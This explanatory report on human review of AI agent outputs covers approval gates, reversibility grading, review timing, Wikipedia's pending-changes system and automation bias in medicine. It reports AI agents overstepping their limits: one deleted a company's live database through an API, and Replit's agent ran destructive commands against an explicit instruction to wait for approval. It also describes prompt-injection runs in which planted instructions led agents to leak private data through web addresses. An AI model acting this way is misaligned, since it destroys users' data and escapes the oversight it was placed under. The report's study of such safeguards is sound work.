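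If a person had deleted the same data through Railway's website, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could have cancelled during that time. The API had no such delay, so the deletion took effect at once. It also made the customer's backups look unavailable. But Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of fire or equipment failure, and its staff recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery. The recovery could not undo the disruption that the loss had already caused to PocketOS and the rental firms that depend on it.

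Another Railway customer seems to have been less lucky. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for help after using the same delete command on the wrong one of two storage volumes. The post doesn't mention an agent. In the last post in the thread, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the website.

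That answer seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps off-site copies whether or not a customer has set up backups. Perhaps no usable copy of that volume existed, or the support employee didn't know about the copies. Publicity may also have mattered. Railway's first messages to PocketOS also suggested that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware, but Crane's complaint had spread widely by the time Railway recovered it.

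On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, a deletion through the website was restorable for two days, while the same deletion through the API was at best hard to recover, because recovery depended on Railway's staff and on copies that customers could not reach. A designer deciding whether to hold such a command for review should not count on that kind of recovery. It makes sense to treat a deletion as irreversible until someone has tested the restore successfully.

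### How a system chooses what to hold

The simplest method is a fixed list of tools that need approval, such as the four in Inngest's sample code. The program checks each action against the list, so whether an action needs approval does not depend on the model's judgement. Similarly, NaSh can't undo effects outside the user's computer, so it blocks them unless the user gives permission.

A list of tools is crude because one tool can do both harmless and destructive things. Waghmare and Sufi tried to solve this with a classifier that also uses the details of each request. They compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. Each tool starts with the grade of its most serious effect. Rules can then lower the grade for narrowly defined uses, such as previewing an edit without saving it. Starting with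 SELECT, the usual word for reading data, isn't enough for a database command to count as harmless, since the command may trigger a function that changes something. The classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

The registry lists 333 tools as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, it grades 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These are draft judgements that Waghmare and Sufi made with the help of AI.

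The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows its designers' specification but not whether that specification is right. In a second test, Sufi regraded 150 of the tools, left two undecided, and agreed with the registry on 75 of the other 148. He chose a stricter grade for 67 and a more lenient one for six. Of the 31 tools listed in the registry as exactly restorable, he kept only one in that class.

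Even this second opinion is weak evidence. Sufi graded 139 of the tools by approving an AI's proposals in batches. At least one proposal was wrong, because the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect when the tool has an option to write a file. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions, for example about whether outsiders would notice a change. But if a co-author of the scheme can't reproduce its grades, an ordinary developer who fills in such a list will probably do no better.

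Developers could instead rely on the labels that toolmakers attach under the Model Context Protocol, which mark a tool as read-only or destructive. For 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, those labels led to a different grade from the registry's. Using the labels would have removed the approval requirement from 20 tools and added it to 41 others. The protocol includes a warning against trusting labels from untrusted sources.

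Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take another approach and search for a way back before letting an action run. People first write down, for each tool, which other tools can reverse it and how much is lost. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

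φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

POLAR blocks any action whose sequence scores below 0.80. Suppose the only way to reverse a booking is to cancel it, and the designers have set the loss from the cancellation fee at 0.3. If the confidence in that entry is 1, the step scores 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7, so POLAR blocks the booking.

Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service with six models and three lines of business. For airline tasks, POLAR raised the average task score of four models and lowered that of the two strongest. For retail tasks, it raised the score of only one model, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Scores rose in eight of the eighteen combinations. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented. They suggest that blocking actions that can't be undone can keep models from completing tasks, probably because customers often want those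 actions. A version of POLAR that requires the user to confirm such actions might do better, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for the version that refuses them.

Many companies use risk tiers, which combine reversibility with the size of the possible harm. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions on their own, notify an operator as they take medium-risk actions, and wait for approval before doing anything high-risk or irreversible. AWS advises enforcing the tiers at a gateway between the agent and its tools, and putting an automatic filter in front of the human reviewers.

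Considering both factors is sensible. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had to run their businesses without it in the meantime. There is little reason to review an email that says "thanks, see you Tuesday," even though it can't be undone. The middle tier needs care, since Waghmare and Sufi's tests suggest that undoing an action becomes riskier as other people build on the result.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, software that grades each step of an agent's work as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and shows the grade to the user. Before a rollback, it also warns the user about effects that it can't automatically put right. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery, and trusted the agent more, with TaskVM than with a chat interface. The agent's actions and their results were the same in both conditions,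 so the study measured how people felt about recovery, not whether they would recover more in practice. Greater trust could be a drawback if it made them check less.

A third method leaves the choice to the model, which its developer trains to ask for approval before consequential steps, as OpenAI did with Operator. In principle, a model can do better than a list because it can consider a message's content and recipient. It might ask before sending a reply that mentions a competitor's discount, but send a simple thank-you without asking.

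But a model that usually asks may still go ahead without asking. Lemkin had told Replit's agent not to proceed without his approval, and it ran the destructive commands anyway. Summer Yue's agent lost the instruction altogether. Training a model to ask should be more reliable than an instruction in the prompt, which the software may delete, but it still isn't a guarantee. Developers can give the model tasks with consequential steps and count how often it stops first. If it stops at nine steps out of ten, the user can't review the tenth before it happens. A gate in the software can require approval for the most dangerous tools whatever the model does, and leave the model to judge when to ask about the rest.

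### The hold share

Whichever method a system uses, reviewers can catch only what it holds, so the fraction of harmful outputs that they stop before release is:

fraction stopped = hold share × catch rate

If the wholesaler's gate holds half of the leaking emails for review and the sales manager catches 70 percent of those, she stops 35 percent of the leaks. Even if she caught every leaking email the gate held, she would stop only half of the leaks.

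Waghmare and Sufi provide one of the few measurements that can serve as a hold share. They took 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and worked out where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. In 949 of the runs, the material the agent read contained hidden instructions meant to trick it into doing harm. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. The other 1,209 runs were harmless and show how many unnecessary approval requests each rule would have caused.

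The last column of the table assumes that reviewers catch 70 percent of what they see. The wholesaler invented this figure, and nobody measured a catch rate in these runs.

| What the system holds | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions held, out of 29 | Hold share | Stopped at a 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 | 31% | 22% |
| Every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 | 62% | 43% |
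| Actions chosen by reversibility, taking into account what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 | 100% | 70% |

Holding only the most severe actions for review cuts the number of requests by more than 40 percent, but 20 of the 29 harmful actions then go through without review.

Sorting actions by reversibility caused nine more interruptions than holding every change, although Waghmare and Sufi had hoped it would cause fewer. About 85 percent of the harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task would have paused at least once. The researchers also simulated saving a copy before the agent added text to private files, so that those actions no longer needed approval, but this removed only one request from all the harmless runs.

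The perfect score in the last row depends on how the third rule treats fetching web pages. Although fetching a page changes nothing, the request goes to whoever runs the site, and an agent can put private information in the web address. The rule therefore holds these requests once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. All 11 of the additional harmful actions it held were such requests. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetching a page as ordinary reading, the number of harmful actions held fell back to 18.

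Twenty-nine actions are also a small sample, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the rules. The calculation in the last column assumes that reviewers catch the same fraction however many requests they receive. If reviewers grow careless as requests increase, a rule that holds more actions for review can lose part of its advantage.

Outside such tests, the hold share is hard to know because nobody has a full list of the harmful outputs that were not held. Designers tend to think about the routes they built for people. Railway's website had a confirmation step and a 48-hour delay, and its own agent prepared destructive changes for the user to review before they took effect. The PocketOS agent instead sent its command directly to the API, where Railway's hold share was zero, so a more careful reviewer at the website would have made no difference.

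Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, so it now applies however the command arrives. If the agent's token had been limited to the test system, it could not have deleted the live data at all. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "least privilege", giving an agent only the access its task requires, first among ten principles for managing agents. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that customers could easily end up with a broader one than they needed.

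The new delay protects the storage volume that contains a database, but an agent with the database's password could still log in and empty the tables. Because the volume would remain in place, Railway would have no deletion to postpone, and the customer would have to rely on a backup.

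## How long to hold an output and what happens when time runs out

The length of a hold is the time an output waits before release, which a designer can set in a configuration file. Checking time, the number of minutes a person spends examining the output during that wait, is usually far shorter. A longer hold makes it more likely that somebody will look at the output, but it doesn't make that person look for longer. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay gives a customer two days to look at the account, but a customer who looks within the first hour still has to notice that something is wrong, and the delay doesn't help one who first looks on the third day.

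### What a few minutes of reading finds

In 1946, B. O. Koopman wrote a report for the US Navy on the mathematics of searching for something whose position is unknown. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher on how much time AI saves, applies Koopman's detection law to a person checking an AI draft:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

V is the checking time in minutes, κ (kappa) is the mean time it takes to find an existing error, and s(V) is the chance that the reviewer has found the error after V minutes. The formula assumes that she searches steadily and gets no better idea of where the error is as she goes on, so her chance of finding it is the same in every minute until she finds it. If κ is five minutes, that chance is about 18 percent. About 82 percent of errors are still undiscovered after one minute, 82 percent of those after two minutes, and so on.

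| Checking time | Errors found, if κ is five minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18% |
| 2 minutes | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 86% |
| 20 minutes | 98% |

These figures are the same whether the system held the item for an hour or a day. The five minutes is Lijo's illustration rather than a measurement, and κ varies widely between errors. It would have been much shorter for the invented quotations in Judge Neals's court opinion than for the misstated outcomes.

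With delayed release, a reviewer who would have found the error may still be too late. The catch rate therefore splits into two parts:

fraction stopped = hold share × chance that review finishes in time × s(V)

Suppose the wholesaler's system holds 90 percent of leaking emails, the sales manager reviews 80 percent of those before the delay ends, and she catches 63 percent of the leaks she reviews by reading each email for five minutes. She stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.45 of the leaks, so more than half go out even though each of the three rates is well above half.

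| Change to the arrangement | Leaks stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Hold every leaking email | 51% |
| Lengthen the delay so that she finishes 95% in time | 54% |
| Lengthen the delay so that she finishes all of them | 57% |
| Read for ten minutes and still finish 80% | 62% |

If she keeps reading each email for five minutes, she can't stop more than 57 percent, however long the delay. She would find more in each email by reading for ten minutes, but she may not have the time. If she doubles the reading time and finishes half as many emails, the fraction stopped falls to 31 percent. With the same total effort, she could read every held email for four minutes and stop 50 percent, because she finds more in the first few minutes on an unread email than in extra minutes on one she has already looked through. This holds only if she can't tell which emails are riskier.

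The three numbers must also be specific to emails that contain leaks. If leaks tend to occur in long, complicated emails, which she is most likely to leave unfinished, then an 80 percent completion rate measured over all her mail overstates how often she finishes the ones with leaks.

### Experiments with more and less time

Experiments on AI advice provide some evidence that people find more errors when they have longer to look. In the first experiment of *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw each student's details alongside an AI prediction, and had been told that the AI was 85 percent accurate. The screen kept them on each student for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so these cases resemble seeded errors.

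People rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. The gain is uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the trend runs from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate. The gain is also smaller than the detection law predicts. If a reviewer finds 48 percent in ten seconds, κ is about 15 seconds, and she should find 80 percent in 25 seconds.

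The other 28 cases suggest a reason. The AI was wrong on its own in about seven of them, but people disagreed with it only about a tenth of the time, at every duration. They had learned to recognise some mistakes but not others, and more time didn't help them catch the rest.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) hurried people instead. Participants used a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. In the larger experiment, with 316 people, half saw a clock counting down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The clock turned red at zero, but nothing else happened.

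Among people who saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, the deadline cut the average time from 76 seconds to 41 seconds. They followed faulty advice 59 percent of the time with the deadline, compared with 41 percent without it. Their average score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, because following the AI is quick and usually right. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the deadline did almost no harm.

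An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found that time pressure did not significantly increase faulty agreement. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure, and people who had been hurried kept working at much the same pace once the pressure was removed. This may have weakened the comparison. It also suggests that giving a hurried reviewer a longer deadline doesn't necessarily slow her down.

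In a pathology study, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a measure of how closely people followed AI advice rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure doesn't separate good advice from bad, so some of the extra agreement may have been justified. Time pressure can also reduce reliance. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao in which people decided alone before seeing the AI's answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less, presumably because they kept their original decisions.

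The extra seconds have to come while the person can see the output. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan and Yin (2026) made people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before a chatbot's answer began to appear. The wait didn't change how they used the chatbot, but those who waited only two seconds rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Participants attributed the delays to the AI deliberating. A pause before the draft appears therefore can't replace reading time, and it may make the reviewer think better of the draft than it deserves.

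All of these tasks took people about a minute or less, and most of the participants were not experts. The results support the general direction of the detection law, but they don't support any particular value of κ for an email or a court ruling.

### How long a reviewer should read

Since each further minute finds less, there comes a point at which reading on costs more than it saves. Lijo works out where, using four quantities:

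- q is the chance that a draft contains a harmful error.
- κ is the mean time to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- c is the cost of an error that escapes, also in minutes, whoever ends up paying it.

After V minutes, the chance that the draft has an error the reviewer hasn't found is q·e^(−V/κ). Another minute turns it up with a probability of roughly that figure divided by κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. She should stop when one more minute of reading saves only one minute on average:

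q·e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The threshold q† is the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. Below that rate, V* is zero and the reviewer should let drafts through unread. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, because an error takes ten hours to sort out. This makes q† 5/590, or about 0.85 percent.

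| Drafts with an error (q) | Best checking time (V*) | Errors found | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that the same share of faulty drafts goes out in the first row and the fourth, even though the AI improves twentyfold between them. A reviewer who follows the formula always stops when the remaining risk falls to q†. With a better model, the risk starts closer to q†, so she stops sooner. The improvement saves her time, but it reduces the share of faulty drafts that go out only when the model is good enough to go unchecked.

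The catch rate falls from 96 percent to 15 percent over the same four rows. A manager who measured it before and after a switch to a better model might accuse the reviewer of laziness, even though she was spending her time exactly as the formula recommends. To judge her, the manager needs to know both the fraction of errors she caught and the number that went out.

For a better model to reduce escaped errors, an organisation has to stop the reading time from shrinking. If the reviewer still reads for 12.3 minutes when the error rate drops from 10 percent to 2, only 0.17 percent of drafts go out with an error. Making errors easier to find also helps. If κ falls from five minutes to two, perhaps because the agent attaches its sources, q† falls to 0.34 percent.

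In the formula, irreversibility raises c, the loss from an escaped error, measured in minutes. If c is 6,000 minutes instead of 600, a reviewer facing a 2 percent error rate should read for 16 minutes rather than four. If the organisation can undo the error afterwards with 20 minutes' work, q† rises to 50 percent and nobody should check beforehand. But much of the loss often falls on someone else. The wholesaler's competitor pays for a leaked discount, and a sales manager who counts only her own inconvenience will stop reading too early.

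A reviewer will also stop too early if she trusts the agent too much. Lijo calculates that if she thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, she will save about 12 minutes of review per draft but let ten times as many errors through, and lose 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with them. If she thinks errors are ten times more common than they are, she loses only about seven minutes. These figures apply when the true error rate is above about 8.5 percent. Between 0.85 and 8.5 percent, the overconfident reviewer doesn't check anything.

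An organisation also cannot assume that the error rate has fallen below q†. To be 95 percent confident of that in Lijo's example, it would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Approving 352 drafts in a row doesn't count, because a careless reviewer approves bad drafts too.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula for V* assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new errors, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to read. It also leaves out false alarms and treats every minute of her time as equally valuable, which isn't true when other drafts are waiting.

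The assumption that the reviewer keeps reading after she finds an error matters less than some of the others. If she stops at the first error, the share of drafts that go out faulty varies slightly with how often the model makes errors. Lijo puts it at 0.60 percent when 30 percent of drafts have an error and 0.84 percent when 2 percent do, so slightly more faulty drafts get through when the model is better.

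Assuming a steady chance of finding the error is a more serious simplification, because people often find the obvious mistakes quickly and then spend a long time finding nothing. When Lijo tried detection curves of other shapes, checking time no longer rose with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changed as the model improved, but overconfidence still never made the work slower or better.

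A search can also be finite. A reviewer comparing nine figures in a brief with nine figures in the accounts is finished after nine comparisons, and if she makes each one correctly she will catch every discrepancy, so a checklist is more useful to her than a set review time. A reviewer who doesn't know about the confidentiality promise can't tell that an output breaks it, however long she looks. Her detection curve levels off well below 100 percent, and the formula would assign her extra minutes in which she finds nothing.

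Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers but none of it on people. The prediction that a better model leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged assumes that reviewers act sensibly, and real ones may read for too long out of habit or hardly read at all.

### Time to ask someone

A long hold can be useful when the reviewer needs information that isn't on the screen. The assistant at the wholesaler could get what she needs from the sales manager in a thirty-second call, but the manager is on a plane, and she may wait hours for someone to pick up.

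British payment law now allows for this kind of waiting. A bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. The government's policy note on *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* explains that this left little time to investigate authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves. The customer has already approved the payment, and asking her to confirm it again is unlikely to help while she still believes the criminal's story.

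Since 30 October 2024, a bank may hold a payment for longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), it must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* sets out the limits. The bank may use the delay to contact the payer or others, such as the police or another bank. The delay may last only as long as that purpose requires, and cannot extend past the end of the fourth business day after the order arrived. The bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they need to do.

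An ordinary payment therefore goes through as quickly as before, and only a suspicious one waits. This avoids the main drawback of the three-hour delay that would have saved the wholesaler, which was that it slowed every reply to catch one. But the protection now depends heavily on the step that picks out suspicious payments. If a fraudulent payment looks normal, the bank has no grounds to start the four-day hold.

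The rule lets banks impose a hold but doesn't require them to. It is evidence of how lawmakers think a hold should work, but it doesn't show how much fraud a hold prevents. An agent's designer could copy the arrangement by releasing routine emails after a minute and holding any that mention a third party's prices until somebody has checked with the account manager, since the delay is useless without that check.

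### When nobody has decided

Some holds will expire before anyone has read the output. Suppose the wholesaler's system holds 500 emails in a month, 20 of which contain a leak. The sales manager reads 400 of them for five minutes each and so finds about 10 of the 16 leaks they contain. The other 100 emails, which contain the remaining four leaks, are still unread when their holds expire.

| What happens to the 100 unread emails | Leaks stopped, out of 20 | Harmless replies lost | Further cost |
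|---|---|---|---|
| The system releases them | 10 | 0 | Nobody has looked at four of the leaks that go out |
| The system discards them | 14 | 96 | Customers wait for answers that never come |
| A colleague reads 80, then the system releases the rest | 12 | 0 | Nearly seven hours of the colleague's time, and later replies |
| They wait until the sales manager has read them | 13 | 0 | More than eight hours of her time, and much later replies |

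Discarding the emails stops the most leaks but also loses 96 good replies. That is 24 lost replies for each additional leak stopped, so discarding makes sense only if a leak does at least 24 times as much damage as an unanswered customer. Leaking a confidential price might do that much damage, but a typing error doesn't, so the system should send the email if a typing error is the only risk.

Discarding an output can also do irreversible harm. If an agent drafts a notice that has to reach a court by Friday and the system discards it on Thursday night, the client may lose the right to appeal. Refusal is therefore not always safe, though designers tend to treat it that way because no action is taken. At the very least, the system should notify someone when it discards a draft. Otherwise the person who expected it to be sent may assume that it was.

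Passing the output to a second reviewer works well if that person is free when the first isn't. Inngest's sample code gives each of two people four hours, so both may be asleep when their turn comes. The second reviewer also needs the knowledge and authority to decide, and the designer still has to choose what happens if that reviewer runs out of time too.

The row with no time limit looks attractive on paper. It has had a long trial on Wikipedia.

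### Waiting without a limit on Wikipedia

Most editions of Wikipedia publish edits immediately and rely on volunteers to remove bad ones. In 2008 the German edition introduced an approval system called Flagged Revisions, and about two dozen others followed. Edits by trusted users still appear immediately, but edits by newcomers and people without accounts wait until a trusted volunteer has looked at them. Until then, most readers see the last approved version. The wait has no time limit, so an edit that nobody looks at stays hidden.

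In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) examined 17 Wikipedia editions for the year before and the year after each introduced the gate. They counted published edits that were later reversed. The monthly number fell immediately by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts and by 1.76 for first-time registered editors. It didn't change significantly for returning registered editors, most of whose edits the gate didn't affect. This makes it more likely that the gate caused the fall, since general changes at Wikipedia would probably have affected all three groups.

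A standard deviation here measures how much an edition's monthly count normally varies, so these figures can't be converted into a percentage of bad edits stopped. They aren't a catch rate either, because an edit counts as bad only if somebody reversed it. The data therefore omit any plausible falsehood that a volunteer approved and nobody questioned.

Tran and colleagues found that the gate had small or uncertain effects on participation, though many Wikipedians had feared it would drive people away. People without accounts made somewhat fewer edits, and newcomers were slightly less likely to come back, by about 2 percent in one group. The gate kept bad edits out of sight, but knowing that someone would check their edits did not lead people to submit better ones.

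At the time of the study, an edit by someone without an account typically waited two hours for review on the German Wikipedia, which had nearly 20,000 reviewers, and more than 13 days on the Russian Wikipedia, which had about 2,400. Tran, Take and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, found edits on the Ukrainian Wikipedia that had waited more than five months.

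Edits received very little scrutiny in those months, and an edit could wait 27 days and then get only a ten-second look. Volunteers disagreed about whether they were supposed to check facts or only stop obvious vandalism, and one asked whether a reviewer should have to track down an offline book to verify a scandalous claim. Some reviewers followed a few articles closely, while others glanced at changes to thousands.

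Some of the smaller editions didn't have enough reviewers, so they asked for a setting that shows everyone the newest version, with a notice if nobody has reviewed it. In effect, they changed the default to immediate release. Tran and colleagues (2024) conclude that this removes nearly all the benefit of the gate, because readers can see vandalism again, and that it gives experienced editors less reason to review changes.

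The Wikimedia Foundation stopped adding the review gate to more language editions of Wikipedia in 2017. Its staff told the researchers that people there believed the system did harm but couldn't point to figures showing it. German Wikipedians, who had enough reviewers to keep the wait short, had voted 905 to 362 to keep the gate after its trial year.

### Approvals that go stale

Circumstances can also change during a long hold. If the sales manager lands at 4:15 and approves a reply that the agent wrote at 2:00, the reply may no longer fit. The café chain might have written again to double its order, or a colleague might have offered 15 percent by phone. The draft would not show either change, so a manager who read it carefully would still approve it with confidence.

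Circumstances can also change between approval and release. Suppose an agent asks at nine in the morning to restore a shop's database to its state the night before, and the owner approves at once. Another job is running, so the agent doesn't run the restore until three. The owner agreed to lose a few early orders, but the restore erases most of a day's. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and it can cause harm even when the reviewer's decision was right at the time.

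A rough estimate of the risk uses the same kind of curve as the detection law. If H is the length of the wait and τ (tau) is the mean time between changes that would make the approval wrong, then:

chance that the approval is stale = 1 − e^(−H/τ)

If something relevant to a customer's terms changes once every 30 days on average, an approval has about a 3 percent chance of being stale after one day and about a 21 percent chance after a week. For a share price or a hotel room, the average time between changes may be minutes. A longer hold makes the reviewer more likely to finish, but the added benefit shrinks as that likelihood nears 100 percent, and the risk of a stale approval keeps growing.

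The usual way to avoid acting on an outdated approval is to let approvals expire and have the program check, just before it acts, that the facts the reviewer relied on still hold. If the customer has written again or the database has new orders, the program should request approval again. This works only for facts that someone thought to list, and each new request adds to the reviewer's workload. Each approval should also cover only one exact text or command, so that nobody can substitute a different one after the review.

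Wikipedia ties its approvals to particular versions in this way, which causes problems when reviewers fall behind. Every edit made after an unreviewed one has to wait too, even if it comes from a trusted user, because it builds on the unreviewed text. Most readers see the last approved version while editors work on a newer one, and the two differ more as the backlog grows. If a minister resigned and a reliable editor recorded it the same day, readers could still see her listed as in office weeks later because nobody had reviewed a stranger's earlier change to another paragraph.

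## What reviewers catch in AI-drafted documents

Once a reviewer has an output and time to read it, the result depends on her catch rate, the share of errors she catches. Most measurements come from medicine, where researchers can show doctors a wrong output and compare their answers with a known correct one. Measured catch rates range from about 20 percent to more than 80 percent. Reviewers tend to do best when an error looks odd or when they can check it against a record, and much worse when the error is a plausible judgement or an omission.

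### A wrong category on a mammogram

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologist chose a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks, while the screen showed a category that supposedly came from an AI system. This suggestion was always right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It was wrong for 12 of the other 40.

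| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen almost no benefit from experience. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to Inside Precision Medicine, chose the correct category less than half the time in those cases.

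The last column slightly understates the catch rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and then choose a different wrong category. Both columns come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, so they don't show how often the same radiologists would have been right about those 12 mammograms without one. Some of the 12 may have been hard to read.

The researchers simulated the AI, so the result describes how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a capable system, and better models since 2023 haven't made it obsolete. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists might look more carefully when somebody's treatment depends on the answer.

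*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers checked brain scans from 20 cases for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, once with AI markings and once without. In some cases the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers correctly rated those cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false marking. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 correct readings to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

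Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experts are immune to AI errors. Experience may have helped more here than with the mammograms because an aneurysm marking points to one spot, which an expert can check and recognise as a harmless variation. A BI-RADS category sums up a whole image, so an expert has to judge the whole image herself to know whether the category is wrong.

Incorrect advice may mislead doctors about as much when they think it comes from a human expert as when they think it comes from an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as either an AI's or a human expert's, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. If so, a hospital that replaced an AI's draft with a respected colleague's would still have to worry about how well the reviewer checked it.

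### Wrong advice from a language model

Newer trials use written cases and language models. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the recommendations unchanged, while the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

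The physicians who received unchanged advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those who received some faulty advice. On a broader score of reasoning quality, the two groups averaged 84.9 and 73.3 percent.

These averages understate how badly the planted errors misled people, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If that group did as well as the first on those three cases, it put the right diagnosis first in only about 62 percent of the other three:

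(90.5 + 61.7) / 2 = 76.1

That would still be a better result than the radiologists had with wrong suggestions. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, could use other medical resources, and didn't have to open the AI's advice. The trial shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the AI course.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the set-up with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. It mainly tested a warning display, which raised scores by 7.6 percentage points. Both groups saw the errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much the faulty advice lowered scores.

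Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. So a draft can keep a reviewer from using what she knows. If it confidently gives the wrong diagnosis, she may stop looking for the right one, which she might have found on her own.

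### Errors the reviewer could check

The same article reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. This fits the studies in which reviewers did well, since those reviewers usually had a ready way to check the output.

An older example comes from electrocardiogram machines, many of which automatically interpret their recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, which implies that they caught about 75 percent of the errors. In a tenth of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. A clinician can check the label by reading the recording.

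Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found a higher catch rate at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then, after an hour's break, by editing drafts from a language model. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

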